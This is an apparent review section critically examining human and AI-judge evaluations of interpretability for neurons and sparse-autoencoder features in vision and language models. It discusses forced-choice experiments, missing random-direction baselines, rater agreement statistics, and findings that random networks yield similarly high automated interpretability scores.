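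The scores also measure something different from the experiments of 2020 to 2023, because raters did not have to predict anything. A generator trained on photographs tends to produce clean, recognisable objects, and raters score those higher. The researchers made sure that all three methods activated the features about equally strongly, which rules out pictures entirely unrelated to the feature. But an image can activate a feature strongly and still contain prominent objects that have nothing to do with it. When the researchers used a generator trained only on faces, automatic measures of image quality fell, and they accept that the explanations depend on the generator.

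Their own example of a feature connected with tennis shows that a clear picture can leave out a lot. At lower activations, the generated images showed green surfaces and painted lines, often with no ball. As the activation rose, a tennis ball appeared and came to dominate. A rater who saw only the images from the highest activations would probably write "tennis ball" with some confidence and leave out the court.

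People's confidence in their description of a feature is a poor guide to how well they can predict its behaviour. Colin and colleagues showed people a MACO image of a feature, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heat maps of where it responded. People then either described the feature or clicked where they thought it would respond in a new photograph. Of the six networks studied, people were most confident in their descriptions for DINOv2, but DINOv2 had the lowest score on the clicking task.

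## Neurons and dictionary features in image networks, and a test that can be passed without an explanation

Participants in the forced-choice experiments of 2020 and 2021 judged units from only one network, GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014. Later image networks have many more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and some were trained on hundreds of times as many pictures. There are two reasons to expect their units to be easier to understand. Networks trained on more data tend to make decisions more like people's, so they may rely on the same image features. Bigger networks also have more units to represent their concepts, which should reduce superposition, so that each unit responds to fewer things.

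### Nine networks of different sizes

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested these expectations on nine networks, from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two of the nine were trained on 400 million captioned pictures instead of about a million ImageNet photographs.

The task was again the forced choice between two photographs. More than 1,900 Mechanical Turk workers gave over 130,000 answers about 767 randomly chosen units, and 76,000 of these passed the quality checks.

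With photographs as reference images, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network. They did no better on any of the newer networks than on GoogLeNet, and slightly worse on the most modern designs. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85% but had no relation to how often people chose correctly with photographs. Feature visualizations helped less than photographs in every network where the researchers tried them.

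The study could have missed a small benefit of size, because Zimmermann and colleagues designed it to detect differences of ten percentage points, the smallest they thought would matter in practice. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), which used automatic measures checked against human judgements, found that among convolutional networks (the older type, such as GoogLeNet), smaller and less accurate ones were usually harder to interpret. So size may help a little within that type.

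### Slightly less extreme photographs

The 80% comes from the easiest version of the task, in which the strongly activating query images ranked roughly 181st to 200th among about 1.28 million training photographs. Borowski and colleagues had suggested using query images that are harder to tell apart, and Zimmermann and colleagues did so for two of the networks. They drew the strong query image from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations and the weak one from the other end of the range, and kept the same reference images.

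Scores fell steeply even at the 99th percentile, and with feature visualizations they came close to 50%. A photograph at that percentile activates the unit more than 99% of photographs do, but about 12,800 others activate it more. What people had learned about the top few hundred images barely carried over to the top 1%. The units that people predicted best in the easy version weren't reliably easier to predict than other units in the harder versions.

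This comparison would be unfair if a unit responded to one thing at its highest activations and to something else just below. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for separate peaks in the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units and found a single smooth curve for each. That doesn't rule this out, because several overlapping clusters of photographs can also add up to a smooth curve. But if a unit does respond to different things at the two levels, a label taken from its top images is incomplete.

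### Units against dictionary features

These scores are all for single units. If networks store concepts in superposition, some directions other than single units should be easier for people to recognise. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared units with dictionary features in two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. They recruited 481 people online and analysed the answers of the 392 who passed the checks.

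They learned the dictionary features by non-negative matrix factorization instead of with a sparse autoencoder. The method starts from a table A of activations, with one row per image and one column per unit, and approximates it as the product of two smaller tables that contain no negative numbers:

A ≈ Z Dᵀ.

Each column of D is a dictionary feature, a list of weights over the layer's units. Each row of Z lists the amount of each feature in one image.

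The researchers paired each of 80 units per network with a dictionary feature. They learned ten features from the whole layer's activations on the 300 photographs that activated the unit most, then kept the feature that was most often the strongest. If a unit responds to both cats and cars, its paired feature might respond only to cats. One group of participants did the forced-choice task with the units and another with the paired features.

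| Experiment | Network | Weakly activating images | Units | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | the unit's weakest | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II | ResNet50 | matched in subject to the strong ones | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III | VGG16 | matched in subject to the strong ones | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, and dictionary features did significantly better in all three experiments. Scores for dictionary features also rose with depth, while scores for units showed no significant trend. To check that the networks used the dictionary features, the researchers estimated how much the network's answer depended on each one. The features mattered about as much as the units in ResNet50 and slightly more in VGG16.

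People understood the units of ResNet50 and VGG16 about equally well, but they understood ResNet50's dictionary features better than VGG16's. ResNet50's dictionary features were also spread over more units, which is a sign of more superposition. Testing only units may therefore underrate networks that use a lot of superposition, and the 2023 finding about size might not hold for dictionary features. The evidence is thin so far, since it rests on a gap of 3.6 points between two networks.

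### Ruling out the monkey

Colin and colleagues used different weakly activating images in the first and second experiments because they had noticed a shortcut in the task. In one of their examples, the weakly activating images make it obvious that the unit is not a monkey detector. A participant who sees a monkey in one of the query images can correctly choose the other without knowing what the strongly activating images have in common.

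The shortcut exists because the photographs come from 1,000 sharply different categories. A unit that responds to fish scales will have fish at the top of its ranking and perhaps dogs at the bottom, and people can easily tell the two apart.

To remove it, the researchers looked up the ImageNet categories of the nine strong images and searched the unit's 400 weakest images for nine with the same categories. Both panels would then show fish, for example, and only the pattern would differ. When they couldn't find enough matches, they widened the search using WordNet, a database that arranges words from specific to general. Within four rounds they found matches for all but one unit, which they dropped.

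With this control, the score for units fell by 2.6 points, a little more than chance variation easily explains. The score for dictionary features didn't fall, so their lead over units grew from 4.7 points to 8.9. People seem to have relied on the shortcut more for units, whose top images were harder to make sense of.

Colin and colleagues looked through the trials by hand and concluded that the control had only partly worked. Widening the search may be one reason. WordNet reaches "placental mammal" a few steps up from "macaque", and that category also covers dogs and whales, so some "matched" panels may still have shown quite different animals. Images in the same category can also differ in colour or background.

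### Sixty percent without the informative images

Colin and colleagues (2026) measured how well people can score by ruling things out. They repeated the forced-choice task from the 2023 study for two of its networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, but replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the unit's ranking, around number 25,000 of 50,000. These images give almost no information about what the unit responds to, so a person who needs that information should score 50%.

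| Network | Trials | Score with mid-ranked images | 95% interval | Score in the 2023 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2,480 | 60.0% | 58.1% to 62.0% | 83% |
| ViT-B/32 | 1,840 | 53.6% | 51.3% to 55.9% | 80% |

People could still see the weakly activating images, which let them rule out some of the wrong query images. If they could do this in one trial out of five and tossed a coin in the rest, they would score 60%.

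The earlier calculation with clusters suggests why the weak images so often have a theme of their own. The images at the bottom of a unit's ranking are at the top of the ranking along the opposite direction, so they too will tend to come from one cluster of similar photographs. Borowski and colleagues' control group, which scored close to 50%, could not have revealed this effect because it saw no reference images of either kind.

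The chance level also depends on the network. Zimmermann and colleagues had scored ResNet-50 at 83% and ViT-B/32 at 80%. Measured from the new baselines, ViT-B/32 leads by about 26 points to 23, which Colin and colleagues present as a reversal of the ranking. But both scores and both baselines are uncertain. If the two 2023 scores are each accurate to about two points, the new lead of 3.4 points has a margin of error of roughly four, so it is safer to conclude that the test can't rank these two networks.

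The baseline also only approximates the part of the original score that people earned by elimination. Participants with nothing else to go on may search the weak images harder than they would if the strong ones had an obvious theme, and some mid-ranked images may carry a little information. The control still shows that 50% is the wrong reference point for this task.

### Clicking and naming

Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks with no wrong option to rule out. They used sparse autoencoders to find dictionary features in six vision transformers, networks that process an image as a set of small patches. ViT-S and ViT-B had learned from labelled photographs, DINOv2 and DINOv3 from pictures without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP from pictures with captions. For each of 559 varied ImageNet photographs, they picked the three features that contributed most to the network's classification.

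In the clicking task, participants studied a feature's visualization, top photographs and heat maps, then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. The researchers scored each click on a heat map of that photograph, giving 1 for the hottest point, 0.5 for a point of average heat for the image, and 0 for the coldest point.

To calculate the score, let p be the share of the image that is no hotter than the clicked spot, and let m be the share that is no hotter than the average. For a click on a spot hotter than average, the score is

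0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m),

and for a click on a colder spot it is 0.5 × p/m. Suppose that a feature responds in one small area, so that 70% of the image is cooler than average and m = 0.7. A click on a spot hotter than 91% of the image then scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.21/0.3 = 0.85, and a click on a spot hotter than only 35% of it scores 0.25.

The researchers treat 0.5 as chance, but the expected score for someone who clicks at random is 0.75 − 0.5m. That is 0.40 in this example, and it equals 0.5 only if half the image is hotter than average.

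More seriously, people tend to click on the main object rather than at random, and a feature that matters for classifying a photograph probably responds there too. The study had no group that clicked without seeing an explanation, so we don't know how well one would have scored. In the MACO pilot, where participants had to say which of two covered patches mattered more, a group that saw no explanation scored 83%.

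In the naming task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. The researchers scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility was the similarity between a description and small crops from the nine photographs, as calculated by a CLIP model, which compares text with images. Descriptions paired with crops from unrelated features score about 0.19, and the highest scores are about 0.35. Agreement was the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

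| Network | Clicking score (×100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B, an ordinary classifier, did better on all three measures than the four networks of similar size that had learned without category labels, although those four are more useful for many other tasks. Scores had no significant relation to performance on classification or on two other vision tasks, but with only six networks, a fairly strong relation could go undetected. The best predictor of scores was how concentrated a feature's response was, with people finding it easier to understand features that respond to one small area than features that respond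 to large parts of the scene.

Plausibility is only a proxy for accuracy, because a description can fit the photographs without naming what the feature responds to. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test written descriptions directly against these networks.

The researchers also trained each sparse autoencoder again from a different random starting point and looked for features that appeared both times. Only about half of the features of CLIP and DINOv3 had a reasonably close match in the second dictionary, compared with 84% for DINOv2. Leaving out the features without a match changed the clicking scores by at most 3.3 points. So people understood these features about as well as the others, even though the second run did not find them.

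### Confidence and accuracy

DINOv2's features drew the most confident descriptions, but the network came last on agreement and clicking and second to last on plausibility. Colin and colleagues warn that a network can feel more interpretable than it is, and note that other researchers have treated DINOv2 as a model of interpretable features.

The differences in confidence are small, however. All six averages lie between 3.38 and 3.68, and DINOv2 leads ViT-B by only 0.07. Without DINOv2, the other five networks fall in nearly the same order on confidence as on clicking, so the mismatch comes from a single network. DINOv2's last place on clicking is also uncertain, because when the researchers scored the same clicks against heat maps from a different method, SigLIP came last and DINOv2 second to last.

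It is safer to conclude that average confidence across the six networks was about the same whether people understood a network's features well or badly. For example, people were almost equally confident about ViT-B and DINOv2, although the two networks' clicking scores differed by 15 points.

The 2023 study has better data on individual answers, because participants rated their confidence in every trial. Confident answers were more often right than hesitant ones for almost all the networks when the reference images were photographs, but for two networks at most when they were feature visualizations.

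One explanation is that people are used to judging whether two photographs show the same sort of thing, but not whether two optimized images do. Practice within the experiment doesn't explain the difference, since participants were told after every trial whether they were right, for both kinds of image. A researcher who labels features gets no such feedback and has to rely on their own sense of being right.

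Some studies still measure interpretability by that feeling. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students looked at visualizations of units and dictionary features and judged whether each was interpretable, answering "Yes", "Maybe" or "No".

### No random directions

None of these three studies included random directions. Zimmermann and colleagues tested only units, and the 2024 study tested units and dictionary features. The 2026 study used units in its forced-choice control and dictionary features in the clicking and naming tasks.

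This matters most for interpreting the scores of about 80%. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes that networks store features in single units. They defend it partly by arguing that it can't be entirely misguided, because people do better than chance. But people might also do better than chance with arbitrary directions. In the invented pool of ten clusters, the top images along a random direction come mostly from one cluster and the bottom images from another, so a person could pass the test by telling the two clusters apart. If random directions in ResNet-50 also scored about 80%, the result for units would mostly reflect how photographs cluster, whereas a score of 65% would mean that units have a real advantage. The 2017 rotation test, in which units matched labelled concepts more often than rotated axes did, makes some advantage likely in networks of that type,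 but nobody has measured it with this task.

The lead of dictionary features is open to a similar doubt. The procedure picks the most common theme among a unit's top 300 photographs, which should produce a tidier set of images whether or not the network treats that theme as one concept. It might do the same for a random direction. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* found that the centres of clusters beat single units even in an untrained network, which gives this doubt some support. Training did change what the images had in common. Before training, an automatic version of the forced-choice test worked best when it compared colours, and afterwards when it compared the photographs' categories.

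The missing comparison might not reverse any of these findings. The 2024 study showed that people recognise the chosen dictionary features more easily than the units they came from, which is useful to anyone who has to label a network. It did not establish whether the features are easier to recognise because they are the network's own concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that sparse autoencoders with partly random components scored almost as high on interpretability as fully trained ones, at 0.87 against 0.90.

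Testing random directions would have added little to the cost of the 2023 study. For one network and one kind of reference image, 63 workers were enough, and each earned $2.79. Including fees and rejected workers, a set of random directions for one network would have cost a few hundred dollars, compared with about $12,000 for the whole study.

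## Human ratings of dictionary features in language models

Most of the image studies asked people to predict how a unit or feature would respond. With language models, researchers have more often shown people text that activates a dictionary feature and asked how clear the feature's meaning is. The weakness of this method, as the BERT study showed, is that people see a theme in most ranked lists of sentences, whether or not the direction behind the list is special.

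Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) took more precautions than most in *Towards Monosemanticity*. At Anthropic, they trained a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, then used a sparse autoencoder to express their activations as 4,096 dictionary features. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every neuron and feature has an activation for each token.

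### One blinded rater

One of the co-authors, Adam Jermyn, scored a mixture of features and neurons without knowing which was which. The researchers thought their earlier work had relied too much on top-activating examples, because many neurons seem to have one meaning at their highest activations but turn out to have several at lower ones. This time they divided the range from zero to the highest activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. Jermyn formed one interpretation of each feature or neuron from the whole range, then scored intervals separately against it. He scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons.

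| What the rater scored | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the activating tokens fit the interpretation | 0–5 |
| How well the tokens that the feature makes more likely to come next fit it | 0–3 |
| If some of those next tokens don't fit, whether their effects are clearly separate in size from the rest | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14, because the one-point item applies only when the next tokens fit imperfectly. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12. The researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, a standard they admitted was subjective.

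Jermyn often found no pattern in neurons and scored them zero, unlike the people who judged neurons in the BERT study and in the study by Geva and colleagues. The high scores for features therefore don't come from someone who sees meaning everywhere. A general tendency to find patterns should also have raised the scores of both neurons and features.

The gap still comes from the ratings of one person, who worked on the project and presumably hoped that features would do better. The blinding may also have been imperfect. Neurons in this model respond to odd mixtures (one responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text), so someone who knew the project could probably tell that many of them were neurons. A test using an AI judge with no stake in the result also favoured features. Anthropic's Claude wrote a description of each feature or neuron, then used it to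 pick out the tokens that the feature or neuron makes more likely, from a list in which half the tokens were random. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

The researchers also excluded from the sample 168 features that never activated and 292 that activated on fewer than one token in a million. They report that almost none of the 292 are interpretable, and suspect that these features are a by-product of training the autoencoder. The 292 make up about 7% of the features that activated at all, so excluding them raises the scores slightly.

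### Why weak activations matter

One of the features responds to Arabic script, which a program can recognise without human judgement. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the tokens in the training text but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature. That share rises to 98% when the feature's activation is above 5 and falls to 25% when the feature is barely active.

A rater who saw only the feature's strongest examples would label it "Arabic script" and find practically no exceptions. The label would be good, but the rater would not learn that three out of four of the weakest activations come from something else. A polysemantic neuron's strongest examples may all come from one of its topics, so a label based on them would stop fitting at much higher activation levels. Checking the label against examples from the whole activation range reveals this.

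Bricken and colleagues found that a feature's strong activations fit its interpretation better than its weak ones. They suggest that the feature's direction may be tilted slightly away from the one the network uses. A tilted direction also responds slightly to other concepts, which is noticeable mainly when the main concept is absent. They argue that errors in interpreting weak activations matter less, because strong activations change the model's predictions more.

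However, examples drawn from equal intervals aren't a typical sample of a feature's activations. Weak activations are usually much more common than strong ones, so the top few intervals may contain only a small share of the tokens that activate a feature, but every interval counts equally. The median score of 12 therefore describes the typical interval, and the typical activation would probably score lower.

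The researchers acknowledge that their sample is small, because scoring by hand is slow, and that they may have missed some polysemanticity in the weak activations. They believe these limits don't affect the results because they looked through many features themselves, and they published all the features so that readers could do the same. However, browsing features without blinding provides weaker evidence than the experiment it is meant to support.

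### The shuffled network

Features could still score highly because of the text, since a sparse autoencoder might pick up word patterns that survive in any network's activations. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each of their trained model's weight matrices, the tables of numbers that training adjusts. This kept the same values but destroyed whatever training had built. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations.

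Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. Others responded to seemingly arbitrary subsets of recognisable kinds of text, such as computer code or the typesetting language LaTeX. The researchers could not make much sense of this second group. They concluded that training creates a richer structure in the activations than the text alone provides.

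This judgement is weaker than Jermyn's, because the people who made it knew that they were looking at the shuffled model. They probably expected nonsense, so they may have given up on a feature sooner than they would have in the trained model. In the noise experiments, people who expected faces reported them. Expecting nonsense could similarly lead people to miss patterns, which would have favoured the researchers' conclusion. The researchers also gave no scores for the shuffled model, and no count of how many of its features belonged to each group. Mixing its features with those that Jermyn scored would have solved both problems.

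Features of the shuffled model might have scored surprisingly well on the rubric. For the feature that responds only to "span", a rater could be fully confident in that interpretation (3 points), find that every activating token fits it (5) and call it highly specific (3). The feature would then score 11 out of 14, well above the researchers' threshold of 8, even though shuffling had undone the model's training. Only the points for next tokens, at most 3, depend on something that shuffling should have destroyed.

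An interval can score 12 only if it earns at least one point for next tokens, so the typical feature interval in the trained model earned at least one. The next-token score is better evidence about the network than the other items, because the autoencoder is never given information about which tokens a feature makes more likely. But Jermyn looked at both the activating tokens and the next tokens before settling on each interpretation, and could have chosen one that covered both.

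In another of the paper's checks, which relies less on labels, the researchers fixed a feature at a high value and had the trained model generate text. The text matched the feature's interpretation, which is easy to verify when the interpretation is "Arabic script". Other researchers have since repeated the comparison with larger random networks, using an AI judge to score the features.

### Later rater studies

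Crowdworkers also rated dictionary features as more interpretable than neurons in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). On a scale from 0 to 100, random neurons averaged 32.6 and random features averaged 52.8. Features that the researchers had picked because they contribute to a particular behaviour averaged higher, at 62.3 for grammatical agreement and 81.5 for classifying biographies. The paper warns that the choice of annotators influenced the results. We also don't know how the crowdworkers would have rated ten unrelated sentences, so it's hard to say whether 32.6 means "slightly meaningful" or "meaningless".

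Most later studies compared one design of sparse autoencoder with another. Google DeepMind ran two of the larger ones. For *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), raters judged 342 features from two language models without knowing which design each came from. They answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" to whether each feature was interpretable. When these answers were scored as 2, 1 and 0, the new gated design averaged 0.13 higher than the old one, with a 90% interval from 0 to 0.26, so the researchers claimed only that its features were at least comparable. The raters based their answers mainly on the examples that activated each feature most strongly.

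The second study, *Jumping Ahead* (2024), corrected this by showing examples from the full range of activations. Five raters each judged one feature from each of 81 autoencoders, for 405 judgements split equally among three autoencoder designs. The three designs got similar ratings. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which accompanied Google DeepMind's large public collection of sparse autoencoders, repeats these findings as evidence about the collection.

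With 135 judgements per design, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. If about half the answers for each design were "Yes", the difference between two designs would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. A tie can also mean the raters would have accepted almost anything. Neither study had people rate neurons, random directions or randomly drawn text, so we cannot tell how much lower a worse method would have scored.

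Smaller studies have the same gap. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports blinded ratings of 100 features on a scale from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern without exceptions), and again finds no significant difference between two types of autoencoder. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two of the authors inspected 30 features per autoencoder, using the top 20 examples for each feature. They set a relatively high bar but warned that raters could be overconfident about a feature that is really polysemantic, or miss one whose meaning is too abstract to spot.

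### Finding the odd text out

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, replaced the rating with a test that has right answers. The rater sees five short texts and tries to pick the intruder, the only one that doesn't activate a given feature. Random guessing is right 20% of the time. The four activating texts all come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, chosen at random, so the test covers weak activations too.

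The two authors took the test themselves on 105 features from a small language model and were right 64% of the time. Corrected for guessing as in the image tests, this means they knew the answer in about 55% of trials. In the strongest tenths they scored 78%. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Imagining a theme does not raise a rater's score on this test, so the 64% is more reliable than a rating.

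The highlighting may have made the test too easy. The researchers highlighted the activating tokens in the four texts and random tokens in the fifth, so that it would look similar. Random highlighting can look odd even to someone who hasn't grasped what the feature responds to. As with the image tests, the study also had no human score for random directions, whose texts may resemble one another enough for people to spot an intruder.

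### What agreement between raters leaves out

Researchers who use AI judges often check them against a few people. Paulo and Belrose found a correlation of 0.83 between their own scores and those of Claude Sonnet 3.5. Jin, Wang and colleagues (*C2R*, 2026) had three annotators each make 450 predictions about 30 features. They reported 97.3% agreement with the AI judge, GPT-5-mini, and a correlation of 0.74. Liu, Li and colleagues (*From Input to Output*, 2026) asked two researchers to rate explanations of 40 features without seeing the AI judge's scores or each other's. For 38 of the 40 features, one researcher agreed with the judge on whether the explanation was good enough, and the other agreed for 37.

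These results show that the judge could replace the two researchers without changing many answers, and that the answers don't just reflect one rater's whim. The researchers must have agreed with each other on at least 35 of the 40 features, since they disagreed with the judge only five times in total. Forty features is a small sample, though, and the 95% confidence interval for 38 out of 40 runs from 83% to 99%.

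Raters can also reach a high percentage of agreement by chance. If nine out of ten texts in a test don't activate the feature, and two raters each answer "no" to nine out of ten at random, they will agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Correlations don't have this problem, so the 0.74 in *C2R* and the 0.78 and 0.81 for the two researchers in *From Input to Output* are safer to rely on than the percentages.

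Agreement between raters is weak evidence of accuracy unless they make their mistakes independently. If two raters each independently get a yes-or-no question wrong with probability e, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 97.3% would then mean an error rate of about 1.4% each. But if both make the same mistakes, they agree every time, whatever the error rate.

Raters of features are prone to the same mistakes for many reasons. They read the same examples, selected in the same way. Anyone who read the Wikipedia sentences for BERT's neuron 221 would probably have agreed that it responds to dates, but the sentences from books would have shown that this was wrong. An AI judge is trained on human writing and may well favor the same themes. In the study by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote and judged the explanations, and the two human raters were experienced in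 interpreting sparse autoencoders. When GPT-5.6-Sol judged a larger set of the same kind of explanations, it agreed with DeepSeek on 80.4% of the pass-or-fail decisions.

It therefore matters that researchers can check a prediction that a text will activate a feature against the network, however many people agree with it, but cannot check an opinion that an explanation is good in the same way. Liu and colleagues tested one part of their explanations against the network. An AI wrote texts that should activate the feature and similar texts that should not, and the researchers measured whether each text did.

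Raters may also agree because they all lack the same evidence. Liu and colleagues compared what activates a feature with what the feature makes the model more likely to write. The two differed for 70.7% of the 215 features with good descriptions of both. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. Raters who see only the activating texts could all agree on "tourism" without learning that the feature promotes destination names.

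### Crowdsourcing beyond the top activations

Having people check a description against the whole activation range is expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, CVPR 2026) presents a cheaper way to do it. They tested it on neurons in image networks, but the principle isn't specific to images.

Crowdsourced studies usually show workers a neuron's top images and ask whether a description fits them. This can't reveal a description that is too broad, such as "animal" for a neuron that responds only to pets. Oikarinen and colleagues instead have workers mark which images contain the concept, without showing them activations, and then calculate the correlation

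ρ = (1/N) × Σ (aᵢ − μₐ)(cᵢ − μ꜀) / (σₐσ꜀).

Here N is the number of images, aᵢ is the neuron's activation on image i, and cᵢ is 1 if the image contains the concept and 0 otherwise. Each μ is an average and each σ is a standard deviation. For a description to be good, activations must be high on images that contain the concept and low on images that don't.

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, estimates that marking every image for a single description would cost about $600. Most concepts are rare, so a small random sample might not contain any examples. The study therefore uses SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to guess which images will affect the correlation most, and shows workers those images more often. To keep the estimate unbiased, an image that is ten times as likely to appear in the sample counts for a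 tenth as much.

Workers' mistakes also matter more when a concept is rare. On Mechanical Turk the researchers measured an error rate of about 13%. If a concept appears in 10 of 1,000 images, workers will correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 others, so about 94% of the marks will be false. Bayes' rule corrects for this by combining the answers with how likely the concept was beforehand. With a 1% starting probability and a 13% error rate, one "yes" raises the probability that the concept is present to 6%, two raise it to 31%, and three to 75%. According to the 2026 paper, choosing the images cuts the number needed by a factor of about 13, and combining the answers with Bayes' rule cuts the ratings per image by a factor of about 3, which makes the evaluation about 40 times cheaper.

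The 2025 version compares five automatic methods for describing neurons, using 100 neurons from each of two networks, at a total cost of $720. The best method, the only one designed to explain the whole range of activations, had an average correlation of 0.19, and the others ranged from 0.12 to 0.16. Even allowing for the workers' errors, a short description captured little of what a typical neuron does. The researchers suspect that newer methods built on language models did worse partly because they use only the examples that activate a neuron most strongly and produce descriptions that are too specific.

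The ranking deserves some caution, because the winning method comes from two of the study's authors and uses SigLIP to find its descriptions. The researchers also used SigLIP to help choose the images and, in their preferred calculation, to set the starting probabilities. When every image had the same 1% starting probability, the method still came first in both networks, but by margins not much larger than the uncertainty.

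The researchers expect the methods built on language models to work better on dictionary features than on neurons, because a feature with one meaning is easier to describe from the examples that activate it most strongly. They also note that crowdworkers may favour simple descriptions over ones that need specialist knowledge, and that adding more crowdworkers would not remove this bias.

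## Interpretable-looking features from random networks and random dictionaries

People can check only a small share of the features in a modern dictionary. The crowdsourcing method of Oikarinen and colleagues cut the price to about 72 cents per description, but a sparse autoencoder can have a million features, and checking one description of each would still cost about $720,000. Many researchers therefore use an AI judge. Two studies have since given AI judges features that ought to be hard to describe, because either the network or the autoencoder contained random numbers in place of trained ones. Many of these features got high scores.

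### How an AI judge scores a feature

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that Cunningham and colleagues later used on Pythia. The method scores a description by how well a model can use it to predict activations token by token. Bills and colleagues applied it to neurons in GPT-2, using GPT-4 both to write the explanations and to make the predictions. OpenAI, where they worked, published explanations for all 307,200 of GPT-2's neurons but acknowledged that GPT-4's were still worse than those written by people.

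Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of computation, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used yes-or-no questions instead. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through a network and recorded where each feature activated. For each feature, the language model Llama 3.1 70B was given 40 short passages with the activating tokens marked and generated a description. A model was then given the description and new passages. In the detection test, it predicted which passages activated the feature. In the fuzzing test, every passage had some tokens marked, and the model predicted whether the marks were in the right place.

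Fuzzing can give a high score to a description that is too simple. Suppose a feature responds to the word "the" only in legal contracts, and the description is just "the word 'the'". A judge can accept the passages where "the" is marked and reject the others, so the description scores well. The same description would be useless in detection, because nearly every English passage contains "the". Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both tests.

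The simplest score is accuracy:

score = (1/M) × Σ 1[ŷₘ = yₘ].

Here M is the number of passages, yₘ is 1 if passage m activates the feature and 0 if not, ŷₘ is the judge's answer, and 1[…] is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if not. Guessing scores 0.5 if half the passages activate the feature. Other studies report the AUROC, the probability that the judge is more confident that the feature is active on a randomly chosen passage that activates it than on one that doesn't. Guessing also gives an AUROC of 0.5.

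These scores now often replace human ratings, mainly because of cost. EleutherAI, the research group behind the method, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. It also found that AI-written explanations resembled human ones. Researchers also trust the scores because of small comparisons between AI judges and people, like those in the previous section. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) relies on such comparisons when it reports that neurons in its new type of network score 0.866, against 0.605 in an ordinary network that predicts text equally well. The paper supplements these scores with a manual examination of 20 neurons. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses the AI judge's score as its only measure of interpretability.

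### Networks with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Thomas Heap and three colleagues at the University of Bristol tested what the score measures. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model, which differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the network's input.

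| Version | Weights | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Step 0 | the model's own starting values, before any training | the same |
| Random, including embeddings | random, with the same average and spread as the trained ones | random in the same way |
| Random, excluding embeddings | random, with the same average and spread as the trained ones | trained |
| Fresh noise | trained | new random numbers every time a token occurs |

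In the fresh-noise version, the network receives no information about the text, so its features can't have a true description. The other random versions still give each token the same list of numbers every time.

Heap and colleagues drew 100 features at random from each autoencoder and had Llama 3.1 70B describe them and do the fuzzing test. In the largest model, the results for the trained network and the three random ones overlapped, while the fresh-noise version scored close to 0.5. Detection results were similar. Relative to the trained networks, the random ones scored lower in the smallest models than in the largest.

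### Features tied to single tokens

Although the scores were similar, the features were different. One feature from an untrained network responded to the word "trainers". In its three strongest examples, the trainers were tennis coaches, devices for practising medical tasks and Asics shoes. A feature from another random network responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. These features respond to a token's spelling, regardless of its meaning in the sentence.

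Heap and colleagues measured this with token entropy. For each feature, they took the texts that activate it most and worked out what share of the total activation falls on each different token. If pₜ is the share of token t, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ.

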